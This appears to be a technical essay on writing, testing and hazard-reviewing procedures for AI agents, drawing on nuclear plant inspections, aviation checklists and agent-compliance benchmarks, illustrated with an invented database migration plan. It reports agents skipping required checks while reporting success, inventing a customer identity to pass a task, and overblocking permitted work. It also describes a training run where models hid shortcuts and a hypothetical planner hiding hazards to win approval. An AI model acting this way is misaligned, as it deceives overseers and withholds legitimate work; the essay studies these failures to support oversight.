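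Every precondition for the deletion is met. The application has stopped using the old database, as the plan required. But the owner knows that `billing_batch`, which produces the customers' invoices, would fail at 02:10 the next morning if the database were gone. The owner refuses to release the hold and asks the billing team to move its program first.

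## Testing whether a well-written procedure works

The release request for the deletion met every precondition in the plan, but deleting the old database would have stopped the company's invoices. A plan can follow every formatting rule and still be wrong about the system it describes.

The NRC (1988) inspected Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska and said its emergency procedures' general adherence to the plant's writer's guide was "very good". One step told operators to stop adding boron, which damps the nuclear reaction, after 275 pounds of boric acid and 275 pounds of borax. The step gave exact quantities and a clear stopping point, but the procedures included no way for operators to weigh either substance. Cooper's staff had noticed this in 1984 and recorded that the plant would develop a method, but it still had none by the 1988 inspection.

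### How plants build and test a procedure

Emergency procedures at US nuclear plants start from an analysis of accidents. After Three Mile Island, plant owners formed four groups, one for each reactor manufacturer, and each group wrote technical guidelines with a general strategy for controlling accidents. Each plant adapts these guidelines to its own pumps, valves and limits, and has to justify any difference that matters for safety. Procedure writers then write the steps, taking their content from the adapted guidelines and their form from the writer's guide.

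Ostrom and colleagues distinguish two tests of a finished procedure. Verification confirms that the whole procedure agrees with the plant's design documents and its writer's guide, so it is broader than a single verification step. Validation confirms that operators can use the procedure. The nuclear industry used the two words so inconsistently that the NRC left the definitions to each plant and specified the results it wanted instead. It expected plants to combine several methods to achieve most of those results.

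The table shows what each method can find. The examples in the first three rows come from Cooper and from Crystal River 3 in Florida, which the NRC (1988) inspected in the same year.

| Method | What people do | A fault it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Compare the text with the technical guidelines and the writer's guide | A step refers to section 9.0 of a document that has no section 9.0 | A gauge that no longer works |
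| Team review | Talk through an accident with the procedure in hand | A supervisor jumps to a later step and skips the caution above it | A switch whose label differs from its name in the procedure |
| Walk-through | Go to each control and show how they would use it | A step calls for 5 feet 6 inches, but the gauge shows feet without inches | How quickly the plant changes during an accident |
| Simulator trial | Run the procedure in real time while instructors introduce failures | The actions take too long or don't bring the plant under control | Anything the simulator doesn't model |

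Cooper had no simulator, so its operators used the one for Dresden, another nuclear plant. Dresden's simulator could not run two of Cooper's emergency procedures, so the operators practiced those in a classroom. When a simulator could not run a procedure, the NRC expected the plant to test it another way. The NRC also wanted scenarios with multiple failures, both simultaneous and sequential.

### What inspectors found in 1988

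The NRC began auditing the new emergency procedures in 1984. At first, it mainly checked whether plants had followed the programs they had promised. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, the agency suspended that work in early 1988 and began checking whether the procedures were technically adequate and usable. Inspectors visited 29 plants between March and October (*Task HF4* gives the number as 28). The NRC published the results in April 1989 as NUREG-1358.

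Six years after the NRC had recommended writer's guides, the inspectors still found many problems. According to Ostrom and colleagues' summary of the report, most of these problems came from weak writer's guides, poor production of the procedures, inadequate verification and validation, and poor training. Some guides were vague about certain kinds of steps. Guide writers had sought little input from the people who would use the procedures, and some guides were written after the procedures they were supposed to govern. In some cases nobody had verified or validated the procedures.

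The reports on individual plants show the results. At Crystal River, one step relied on a control room gauge that had been out of service for what operators called "a long time". They could get the reading elsewhere in the plant, but the procedure didn't send them there. Another step sent operators to a different procedure before they reached the line telling them to start pumping emergency cooling water into the reactor. A third step required someone to reach a circuit breaker in a building that might be too radioactive to enter after a severe accident. The remedy was to have operators close the breaker before contaminated water reached the pipes there.

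Cooper had a broader version of the same fault. Its procedures required people to enter the reactor building during an accident, although the plant had concluded in an earlier analysis that radiation would keep them out. Nobody had compared the procedures with that analysis.

Crystal River had used table-top reviews, walk-throughs and simulator runs, but the person who wrote most of the procedures had also done most of the control room walk-throughs. The NRC thought that familiarity with the procedures made their faults hard to see. It wanted other people to repeat the work, preferably under different management. They didn't need to be licensed operators, whose expertise might also lead them to read past a mistake. An AI planner that tests its own plan is in the same position as the person who wrote and tested those procedures.

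Crystal River's staff also misread terms from the writer's guide. Almost all of the ten people the inspectors interviewed thought "ensure" and "verify" meant the same thing, and operators didn't realize that a step beginning with WHEN required them to wait. A company that gives its agent a list of defined verbs should therefore test whether the agent follows the definitions.

The NRC still judged Crystal River's procedures adequate for continued operation, and the operators considered them a significant improvement on earlier versions. The inspections show that having a writer's guide was not enough, but they can't show how much the guides helped because they didn't compare plants with and without them. In follow-up inspections between October 1988 and September 1991, the NRC (1992) continued to find technical concerns at most of the plants it visited. Some procedures required instruments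 the plant didn't have, or actions that accident conditions would make impossible.

### One reactor's response

The managers of the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho wanted to avoid the faults the NRC had found at commercial plants. They put together a team of operators, trainers, procedure writers, reactor safety staff and human factors specialists. The team drafted the writer's guide before the procedures and kept changing it as they found gaps during the work.

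The procedure writers had trouble applying the draft guide's general examples to the reactor, so the team replaced them with examples from the reactor itself. The two-column layout also left several pages half empty, because some long sequences had no steps that needed a response in the right-hand column. The team switched those sequences to a single column and added a note at each end so that operators would expect the change. An AI plan needs a similar signal, because an empty failure column could mean either that no response is needed or that the planner forgot one.

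Each month, operators discussed the draft procedures around a table. The team used mainly simulator scenarios and walk-throughs for the later tests, and finalized the guide only after testing the procedures this way. Ostrom and colleagues don't report whether operators made fewer errors with the new procedures.

A company could revise its plan format in the same way. After the near miss with the invoices, for example, it could require every deletion step to list the programs that used the database in the past 30 days.

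### When the emergency doesn't match the checklist

A procedure can also fail because its writer expected a different situation. Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* compares what designers of emergency checklists expect with what happens in the cockpit. For this NASA study, researchers interviewed more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies, abnormal situations or accidents, and watched a similar number of pilots in simulator training. They also analyzed incident and accident reports, and checklists from more than 30 manufacturers and airlines.

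When an engine stops, its oil pressure falls, and a crew that sees the oil warning may run the checklist for low oil pressure instead of the one for a lost engine. Designers expect crews to recognize the problem and pick the right checklist, but instructors have often seen this mistake in simulator training.

Designers also expect crews to have enough time to finish a checklist. On Swissair Flight 111 in 1998, the smoke and fire checklists could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete, according to Canadian investigators. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed an unusual smell.

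Another expectation is that the checklist will solve the problem or at least stabilize the aircraft. In 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 completed every relevant checklist for a fault in the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, and still had trouble controlling the aircraft. Their continued troubleshooting appears to have made things worse, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific.

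These cases show that the mismatches occur, but not how often. Burian recommends adding cues that distinguish similar faults, putting exits partway through long checklists, and telling crews what to do and what to avoid if a checklist fails. Designers should also test the checklist at a table and in a realistic simulator with several airline pilots who have different amounts of experience and did not help write it.

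The database plan has exits for failed steps but doesn't limit the total time the application spends in read-only mode, when customers can't change their details. It allows 5 minutes to confirm that writing has stopped, 60 for the copy, 10 for the two counts and 30 for the full comparison. Each limit is reasonable alone, but together they could keep customers waiting for 105 minutes. If the company can accept only 90, the plan needs another continuous step: "IF the application has been in read-only mode for 90 minutes and step 10 has not started, THEN GO TO step 20."

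### A stated basis for each step

At Cooper, one emergency procedure began when the temperature in the drywell, the structure immediately around the reactor, reached 185°F. The plant's staff had taken the highest reading from the previous four years, 171°F, added a margin of 10% and rounded the result. The plant's accident analysis assumed an average starting temperature of 135°F. When the NRC asked the staff to reconcile the two figures, they couldn't show that starting the procedure at 185°F was early enough. A reviewer who saw only the step would have had no reason to question 185°F.

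In an AI plan, the basis for a step should explain why the step is there and which facts it assumes. It should also give the source of each fact and the date the planner checked it. Here is an invented basis for deleting the old database:

| Question | Basis for step 15 |
|---|---|
| Why is this step here? | The company pays to store a database it no longer needs. |
| What does it assume? | Only the application uses `customers_old`. |
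| How does the planner know? | It read the application's configuration file on March 3. |
| What happens if the assumption is false? | Any other program that uses `customers_old` will fail. |

The configuration file shows which database the application uses, but not whether anything else uses the old one. A reviewer who noticed this could ask for the connection log and find `billing_batch` before the agent copied any records.

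A plausible reason can still be wrong, so each assumption needs a source the reviewer can check, such as a log, a file, or a person they can ask. If the planner has no source, it should mark the assumption "not checked". "Standard practice" doesn't count as a source because it contains no fact about this database.

### A trial on a copy

Before the real run, the company can restore the previous night's backup to an isolated server and have the agent carry out the whole plan there, including the deletion. This also tests whether the backup works. The agent's login should work only on the trial server, so that the agent can't destroy the live database if the server name is wrong. The trial server must not be able to email customers or charge their cards. Since it holds real personal data, the company has to protect the server and erase it afterward.

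The trial could reveal that the new database cuts off long names, or that the copy takes three hours instead of one. But if everything goes well, the agent never uses its exits, so the testers should repeat the trial with planted faults, as instructors do in a simulator.

| Planted fault | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Remove one record from `customers_new` before the count in step 9. | Go to step 20. |
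| Change one address in `customers_new` before the comparison in step 9A. | Go to step 20. |
| Stop the comparison program before it reports. | Wait 30 minutes, then go to step 20. |
| Block the switch to `customers_new` in step 10. | Go to step 30. |
| Damage the backup before the deletion in step 15. | Leave `customers_old` in place. |

The trial can't expose every hazard, just as the Dresden simulator didn't cover all of Cooper's procedures. `billing_batch` doesn't connect to the trial server, so the trial deletion would succeed and no invoices would go missing. Customers aren't using the trial server, so the copy may run faster there than on the live system. The trial also uses last night's data, so it won't test a field that another team adds to the customer table this afternoon.

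An agent may also behave differently the next time. One that fails a quarter of its runs will still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 20 with the same confidence would take about 56 successful runs in a row. The company could reduce the uncertainty with fewer runs by saving the commands from a successful trial and having the executor reuse them in the real run, with only the server details changed. The agent would then have far fewer decisions to make.

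### When approval lapses

A procedure can become wrong without anyone editing it, as when a gauge breaks. Crystal River reviewed its procedures on paper every two years but didn't repeat the walk-throughs or simulator runs. The NRC wanted plants to state when they would retest revised procedures, but that doesn't help if the equipment changes and the text stays the same.

Approval of an AI plan should therefore lapse when a fact it depends on changes. It also needs a time limit, because the planner can't list every fact that matters. The one-hour limit on the database owner's release applies only to the deletion, so the plan as a whole needs its own rule:

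> **Approval of this plan lapses IF any of the following is true:**
>
> - Three days have passed since approval and step 1 has not started.
> - Anyone has changed a step, a limit or a saved command since the trial.
> - The tables or fields in either database differ from those in the trial, apart from changes the plan makes.
> - A program that the plan does not list has connected to `customers_old` since approval.
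>
> **IF approval lapses, THEN notify the database owner and do the following:**
>
> - Before step 1: do not start the run.
> - During steps 1 to 9A: GO TO step 20.
> - During step 10: GO TO step 30.
> - After step 10: leave both databases in place and end the run.

The company's monitoring system tests these conditions throughout the run, so the agent can't decide that a change is too small to matter. The number of customer records isn't on the list because new customers sign up every day, and if it were listed, the approval would never last long enough to use. The rule will still cause some false alarms. If an engineer opens `customers_old` with an unlisted tool just to look something up, the company has to review the plan again.

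Under this rule, `billing_batch` would have ended the approval at 02:10 on the first night after the reviewer gave it. The database owner would have learned about the program at least six days before the release request arrived.

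## Whether AI planners write and follow such procedures

The approved database plan protects the customer records only if the agent follows it. If the agent skips the full comparison in step 9A and reports that every record matches, reviewing that step has achieved nothing. Researchers have tested in some detail how well language models follow given procedures, but have done much less to test whether models can write sound ones.

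### SOP-Bench and its scores

Much of the evidence comes from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 2,000 test tasks based on standard operating procedures in 12 areas of business, such as patient registration, dangerous goods and fraud detection. Experts drafted the procedures. A language model then refined them and generated simulated tools and data, which the experts checked. In each task, an agent reads the procedure, calls the tools and gives an answer, which a program compares with the correct one.

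The procedures keep some faults of real documents, such as ambiguous thresholds and irrelevant details. Nandi and colleagues cite a patient registration procedure from a Texas university in which staff verify a patient's insurance in two steps, with no method given for the check and no reason for repeating it. A language model may not know what to do in such a case, though an experienced clerk probably would.

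In the original SOP-Bench tests, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks correctly and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet 63.3%. The best result in each area ranged from 57% to 100%. These models are now old, and a leaderboard, Wizwand's *Instruction-following and procedural reasoning on SOP-Bench*, lists scores of 85% to 100% from April 2026 for three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every score on the leaderboard is a multiple of five, which suggests a small sample of tasks, so the scores may not be comparable with those for the full benchmark.

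An agent can also score highly without doing the work properly. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, found that SOP-Bench's scoring doesn't check what an agent enters into its tools. In the patient registration tasks, the simulated registration tool returned the correct stored result whatever the agent typed. In 68% of the runs scored as successes for the small model Qwen3, and 48% of those for Llama 3.1, the agent had registered a patient with details that contradicted its own lookups.

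### The same procedure, whole or one step at a time

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) uses SOP-Bench to test whether agents follow a procedure more closely when they receive only one step at a time. Schabert and Peters first rewrote the procedures in a formal style, with the same MUST, SHOULD and MAY keywords as Amazon's Agent SOP format. Across 12 domains, the rewriting raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate from 61% to 83%.

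In early experiments, adding the keywords alone made almost no difference, so they don't explain the gain. The version that worked also named the exact tool and inputs for each step, gave a threshold for each decision and covered unusual cases. Nuclear writer's guides include much the same requirements, and this result supports them more directly than the expert judgment behind most of the guides' rules does. However, like the Air Force project on maintenance instructions, this work didn't test hazard review.

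The clearer text also let DeepSeek infer some answers without calling the tools. As a result, the share of its correct answers that came from runs that had not followed the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

The main experiment had 15,475 trials in 13 domains, with four open-weight models. In one condition, the model received the whole rewritten procedure in its instructions. In the other, a separate program released one step at a time, waiting for the model to report a result before releasing the next. A run counted as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools. The table covers 12 domains, omitting video annotation because the many branches in its procedure made this measure unreliable. Each arrow in the table goes from the whole-procedure result to the one-step-at-a-time result.

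| Model | Followed the procedure | Followed it and answered correctly | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

The three more capable models all gave fewer correct answers when they received one step at a time. Ministral's gain in all correct answers was small enough to be due to chance.

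One reason for the losses is that the models had been getting some answers right without doing the checks. This was most common in the "know your business" domain, where an agent verifies a company's details. When the models could see the whole procedure, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that had not followed it. Schabert and Peters say the models called none of the required verification tools in these runs, but their measure shows only that the models called fewer than half.

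When DeepSeek was given the whole procedure in that domain, it answered 73 of 90 tasks correctly, but it skipped most of the checks in 36 of those 73 runs. When it was given one step at a time, it answered only 35 correctly, but it followed the procedure in all 35. A company that looked only at accuracy would give the model the whole procedure, and about half of its correct answers would lack adequate checks.

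The other reason is that a model given only one step can't look ahead. The losses were largest in procedures with many branches. The share of runs that followed the procedure and reached the right answer fell by 21.6 points in video classification, averaged over the four models, and by 14.0 points in the more complex of two procedures for detecting referral fraud. That share rose by 39.8 points in detecting fake web traffic, where models given the whole procedure had often ignored it.

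Giving the model one step at a time made some runs more predictable, which may be the most useful result for a hazard reviewer. GLM 5 used six different sequences of tool calls to handle dangerous goods when it had the whole procedure, but only one when it received single steps. A reviewer can then concentrate on that sequence. But Ministral used more sequences with step-by-step delivery, even though it followed the procedure more often. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the model had to reread the growing conversation at every step.

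The measure of adherence is lenient because it checks only the names of the tools, ignoring their order, what the model entered and whether it used the result. The mismatched patient registrations could all pass. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half, adherence was lower with step-by-step delivery for the two strongest models, falling from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They could not resolve this with a fairer measure because SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each task needs.

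Some of the improvement is also built into the method, because the program withholds each step until the model reports on the previous one. When Schabert and Peters corrected the procedures, they drew on records from step-by-step runs on the same tasks they later used for testing, which may have favored the step-by-step method.

### Enforcing a procedure while it runs

Besides controlling what an agent reads by delivering one step at a time, a company can control what the agent is able to do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compared several ways of making an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash obey customer-service procedures in seven domains, such as banking and hotels. The tasks came from SOPBench, which is a different benchmark from Amazon's SOP-Bench.

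In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it was correctly kept from completing.

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judges each action | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Formal rules (ContrAgent) | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

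The safety column means little without the success column, because a guard that blocked every action would score 100% for safety and complete nothing. Blocking permitted actions is called overblocking, and the second model blocked three quarters of the work it should have allowed. With the procedure in its instructions, the agent also overblocked by refusing permitted requests. Its success rate fell from 87% on the tasks with the fewest rules to 18% on those with ten or more.

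ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, uses rules in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. A program keeps track of the agent's actions and tests each new one against the rules before it runs. A rule for deleting the old database could look like this:

```
(NOT delete(customers_old)) W released(delete, customers_old)
```

The *W* stands for "weak until". The agent may not delete the database until the owner has released the deletion, and if the owner never does, the agent may never delete it. The program applies the rule the same way whichever model runs the agent. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, safety stayed at 98% with formal rules but fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was given in the instructions.

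A formal rule enforces only what its author thought to include. The rule above, for example, leaves out the one-hour limit on releases. If the database owner overlooked `billing_batch` and released the deletion, the program would let the agent carry it out.

SOPBench suits formal rules unusually well because it supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions that a program can translate directly. Real company policies rarely come in that form. For another benchmark with ordinary written policies, Xiao and colleagues included only the 37 rules that a program could check from the agent's tool calls, and left out rules that depended on facts in the company's database. Xiao and Liu also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

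### What happens after a block

Blocking a forbidden action prevents harm but doesn't finish the task, and agents are often bad at finding a permitted way forward. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a model checked each action of two small agents on airline and retail tasks. The checker caught up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. They also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at ZIP code 12345. The test system accepted the invented identity and counted the run as a success.

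Those two models rarely completed the tasks, with or without a checker, so the result may not apply to stronger agents. But Anand and colleagues saw a similar problem in several systems that block actions without offering an alternative. In one run, a judging model blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misapplied a rule about asking the customer for confirmation. The agent kept repeating the same few calls until it reached its limit.

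MENTOR, the system that Anand and colleagues built, also turns a procedure into formal rules, but when it blocks a step, it gives the agent a permitted one instead. It won't let the agent finish while a required action is outstanding, unless the agent has used up a set number of calls. Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. For GPT-5.4 mini, that share rose in all four domains, from 62% to 77%, 49% to 63%, 21% to 40% and 34% to 61%. The gains for some other models are harder to judge. Two tables give different scores for Qwen3 without MENTOR in the same domain, 45% and 28%.

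A second model can also do this job well if it has enough information. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a judge that reads the whole conversation between agent and customer and explains how to fix each action it blocks. The judge raised the share of airline tasks completed in all four attempts from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the conversation, a simpler version of the judge couldn't check whether the customer had agreed, so none of the 104 runs that called for a booking change or similar action succeeded. A guard written in ordinary code, which received only the inputs to each action, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72% to 58%.

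The judging model's poor result in the ContrAgent comparison therefore does not show that all such judges perform poorly. Formal rules work best for conditions that a program can read from a record, such as whether the owner has released a step, while a judging model is more useful when the condition depends on what someone meant.

Results also depend on how the system responds to a violation. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on artificial tasks that required many tool calls in a set order. One setting blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it exactly. This raised average compliance for five of the seven models. Another setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models did worse with it than with warnings or no enforcement. A warning that the agent can override is reasonable for a harmless step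 done out of order, but it would be useless for the deletion, because the second attempt would destroy the database.

Elkoussy and Perez score compliance by giving each rule a weight:

```
compliance = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules / total weight of all rules)
```

An average like this can hide a single serious violation. If the database plan had 20 rules of equal weight, an agent that obeyed 19 of them but deleted the database without a release would score 95%. Still, the score revealed shortcuts that accuracy alone would not have shown. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its steps.

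In the database plan, the program that controls deletions could refuse an early attempt with an invented message like this:

> **Step 15 is blocked** because the database owner has not released the deletion of `customers_old`. The next permitted step is step 14, sending the release request to the database owner.

The agent could still read the whole plan while this program controlled which commands could run. That might avoid the losses seen in capable models when they couldn't look ahead, although Schabert and Peters did not test this combination.

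### Evidence on writing a procedure

In all these experiments, someone gave the agent a procedure or policy to follow. *M4Bench* (2026), which tests agents on hospital records, also supplied a written procedure, and this raised Claude Sonnet's average score over 28 tasks from 0.69 to 0.85. The result shows that a good procedure helps, but the experiment didn't test whether Claude Sonnet could have written it.

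The closest evidence on writing comes from attempts to put existing procedures into a stricter form. After rewriting the SOP-Bench procedures, Schabert and Peters found errors in four domains, including wrong tool names and faulty branches. In a customer-service procedure, the test for escalating a complaint came before the test for whether the agent had resolved it, so the model escalated complaints it should have closed. An AI agent corrected the order within 60 seconds using records of the failed steps. That repair depended on failures that had already happened, whereas someone reviewing a database plan needs to find such a mistake before the first run.

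Anand and colleagues had language models translate written manuals into formal rules. One model wrote the rules, another wrote test cases from the manual, and a program reported any disagreement between the rules and the test cases. In one domain, an agent running on Qwen3 completed 64% of tasks in all three attempts with rules by Claude Opus 5, compared with 34% with rules by a Claude Sonnet model. In a retail domain, the Sonnet model's rules did slightly better, at 46% against 39%. They acknowledge that agreement between the rules and the test cases doesn't prove that the rules capture every requirement.

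Kang and colleagues had a model use an airline's policy to write a checklist for each action. A judge that had only the checklist, and had to block an action for any unmet item, blocked 60% of actions. When the judge could also read the policy and treat the checklist as advice, it blocked 44%, and the success rate on single attempts at tasks that required a change rose from 29% to 44%. The policy's text helped the judge recognize items that didn't apply. So a checklist can look complete but omit the conditions under which each item applies.

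Translation is easier than planning in one important way, because the source document already contains the requirements. An agent that has to move a customer database may start from a single sentence and must discover for itself that `billing_batch` uses the old database. Choosing verbs and conditions carefully won't reveal that. None of these experiments measured how often planners discover such hazards.

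A direct test would give planners realistic systems with known traps, such as a hidden program that depends on the old database, a backup that won't restore, or two servers whose databases have the same name. The experimenter would ask for each plan in both a loose and a required format, then count the traps each plan guards against. Until someone runs such a test, results on following procedures are poor evidence that a planner's own procedure is safe. Elkoussy and Perez make the same point about their compliance score, which is just as high when an agent perfectly follows a harmful procedure as when it perfectly follows a safe one.

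### Training planners to pass review

A company that reviews thousands of plans could use its record of which ones reviewers approved to train the planner, rewarding plans that pass. The planner might then learn to include a backup test because reviewers ask for one, but it might equally learn to leave out whatever makes them object. Both habits would raise the approval rate, so the company couldn't tell from that rate alone which one it was teaching.

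Google reported a related effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

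Something similar could happen with the database plan. Suppose the planner finds `billing_batch` in the connection log. The reviewer sends the plan back if it lists the program and approves it if it doesn't, so training on approvals would reward the omission. The planner might even learn not to open the log, and its plan would then omit the program without stating anything false.

Google's result is only partly comparable, because Google described one accidental training run that penalized reasoning, which is a record of how a model works. A plan is a finished product that other programs can enforce. If the planner leaves an action out of the plan, a program that runs only approved commands will block it, so the planner gains little by hiding it. Such a program can't catch hidden facts. The database plan has the same steps whether or not the planner mentions `billing_batch`, and following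 them perfectly would still stop the invoices.

Rewarding what an agent does may be safer than rewarding what it writes. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small version of Qwen3 with a reward based mainly on whether its tool calls complied with the procedure, and partly on its answers and how closely it matched a reference run. Across the full benchmark, its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57% and its compliance score from 0.56 to 0.78. Both also improved on kinds of task it had not seen in training.

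Their method needs a correct sequence of steps for comparison, which a new plan doesn't have. It also needs careful scoring. For example, a model trained on SOP-Bench's patient registration tasks would earn its reward even when it entered the wrong details.

A company could instead train the planner on trial systems with planted hazards, rewarding it for each hazard that its plan discloses or guards against, but not for approval. A plan that mentioned `billing_batch` would score higher than one that didn't, even if the reviewer sent it back. The company should also keep some kinds of hazard out of training. If approval rates rise but plans disclose no more of those hazards than before, the planner has become better at persuading reviewers without becoming safer.

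## Running a hazard review over the written plan

A reviewer can search the database plan properly only when all its parts are in one place. The table shows the finished plan, an invented example, with its steps renumbered from 1 to 12. The switch to the new database has moved from step 10 to step 7, and the deletion from step 15 to step 12. Exit A replaces old steps 20 to 22, and Exit B replaces old step 30. The plan also has a new step for `billing_batch`, the invoicing program that nearly lost its database.

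| Step | Before acting | Action | Expected result | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can read the connection log. | List every program that connected to `customers_old` in the past 30 days. | The application and `billing_batch` only. | End the run. |
| 2 | The time is 01:00. | Turn on the application's read-only mode. | The application accepts no changes. | Exit A |
| 3 | `customers_old` has logged no writes for 5 minutes. `customers_new` is empty. **Caution:** any change made during the copy will be missing from `customers_new`. | Copy every row of the customer table from `customers_old` to `customers_new`. | 2,013,406 rows, 0 missing, in 40 to 60 minutes. | Exit A |
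| 4 | Step 3 is complete. | Count the rows in `customers_old`. | 2,013,406 within 5 minutes. | Exit A |
| 5 | Step 4 passed. | Count the rows in `customers_new`. | 2,013,406 within 5 minutes. | Exit A |
| 6 | Step 5 passed. | Run the database team's comparison of every field in every record. | 2,013,406 match, 0 differ, 0 in only one database, within 30 minutes. | Exit A |
| 7 | Step 6 passed. | Switch the application to `customers_new`. | After 5 minutes, the application has 0 connections to `customers_old`. | Exit B |
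| 8 | Step 7 passed. | Turn off read-only mode. | The application accepts changes. | Call the on-call engineer. |
| 9 | Step 8 passed. | Ask the billing team to move `billing_batch` to `customers_new`. | Its next run connects only to `customers_new`. | Call the billing team. |
| 10 | No program has used `customers_old` for 7 days. The backup system made B-17 after the last connection. | Restore backup B-17 to the test server. | The restored copy matches `customers_old`. | Keep `customers_old` and end the run. |
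| 11 | Step 10 passed within the past 24 hours. | **HOLD POINT: Database owner.** Send the release request to the database owner. | A signed release within 48 hours. | Keep `customers_old` and end the run. |
| 12 | The owner released this step within the past hour. **Caution:** deletion is permanent. | Delete the database `customers_old` on server db-03. | One database deleted. No backups deleted. | Call the database owner. |

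> **Throughout the run:**
>
> - IF `customers_old` logs a write during step 3, THEN GO TO Exit A.
> - IF the application has been in read-only mode for 90 minutes and step 7 has not started, THEN GO TO Exit A.
> - IF approval lapses, THEN stop as the lapse rule requires.
>
> **Exit A:** Turn off read-only mode, leaving the application on `customers_old`. Send the logs to the database owner. End the run without changing or deleting either database.
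>
> **Exit B:** Return the application to `customers_old`, then follow Exit A.

### Six guide words

The usual method for finding hazards in a plan like this is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Teaching slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, describe it as a structured examination of a process or operation in which a team from several disciplines uses guide words. Engineers developed it for chemical plants and later extended it to complex operations and software. According to UK Ministry of Defence guidance, a team examining work done in stages needs the sequence of operations, for example as an operating procedure.

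*How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) explains that a HAZOP, unlike proofreading, examines what happens when someone doesn't follow the procedure, however accurate it is. A check of the worker's own safety might find nothing wrong with opening a steam valve before a feed valve, but a hazard review would examine how that wrong order affects the reactor, which could overheat.

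Bridges and Clark put the chance of a mistake in following a procedure at more than 1 in 100 in most process industries, and as high as 1 in 10 per task during unusual work. Of the 47 major accidents they compiled, 66% happened during operations such as startup and maintenance, although most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less. They work for a consultancy in this field, and some of their figures come from polling clients. A database migration is similar to these unusual operations, since the company does it rarely and suspends some normal operations to do it.

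Bridges and Clark give the example of BP's Texas City refinery before its 2005 explosion. The site's hazard review assumed continuous running, when instruments in neighboring units would show that a column was overfilling, so the reviewers decided that the column's high-level switch was not critical. During startup, however, operators routinely filled the column past the switch, and odd readings in neighboring units were normal. Bridges and Clark think a review of the startup steps would probably have caught this, though they had the benefit of hindsight.

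The table applies six guide words to step 7, the switch to the new database.

| Guide word | What the reviewer imagines |
|---|---|
| Omitted | The application stays on `customers_old`. |
| Too early or late | The switch happens while the comparison is still running. |
| Out of order | Read-only mode ends before the switch, so customers save changes to `customers_old`. |
| Too much or too little | Only some of the application's servers switch, and both databases collect changes. |
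| Wrong object | The agent switches the test application and leaves the live one alone. |
| Something else done | The agent restarts the application without changing its database. |

For each line, the reviewer writes down the possible harm, looks for safeguards in the plan that would prevent or catch it, and asks for a change if they aren't enough.

### Four findings

Here are four invented findings from a review of the whole plan. The loose version is the original six-line plan.

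| | Step 7 omitted | Step 6 too late | Step 12 does too much | Step 10 on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What happens** | The application stays on `customers_old`. | The comparison is still running at 02:10, when `billing_batch` writes to `customers_old`. | The deletion program removes backup B-17 along with the database. | The agent restores B-17 over `customers_new`. |
| **Possible harm** | The deletion takes the application down. | If the comparison has already checked that record, the change never reaches `customers_new`. | The company has no copy of the original database. | Customers lose a week of changes. |
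| **Safeguard in the plan** | Step 8 can't start until step 7 passes, and step 10 needs 7 days without connections. | None. The watch for writes ends with step 3. | None. The plan forbids it, but the exact command has no option to keep backups. | None. The agent's login can write to both servers. |
| **Change** | None. | Start at 03:00, after `billing_batch` has finished, and watch for writes until step 7 ends. | Keep a copy of B-17 where the deletion program can't reach it. | Use a login that works only on the test server. |
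| **Field that exposed it** | Preconditions | Start time and time limits | Limits, read against the command | Destination named in the action |
| **Would the loose version have exposed it?** | Yes. Line 4 updates the application and line 6 cleans up the old database. | No. It has no times. | Probably not. "Clean up" has no limit to compare with a command. | No, but it has no backup test, so this hazard would not exist. |

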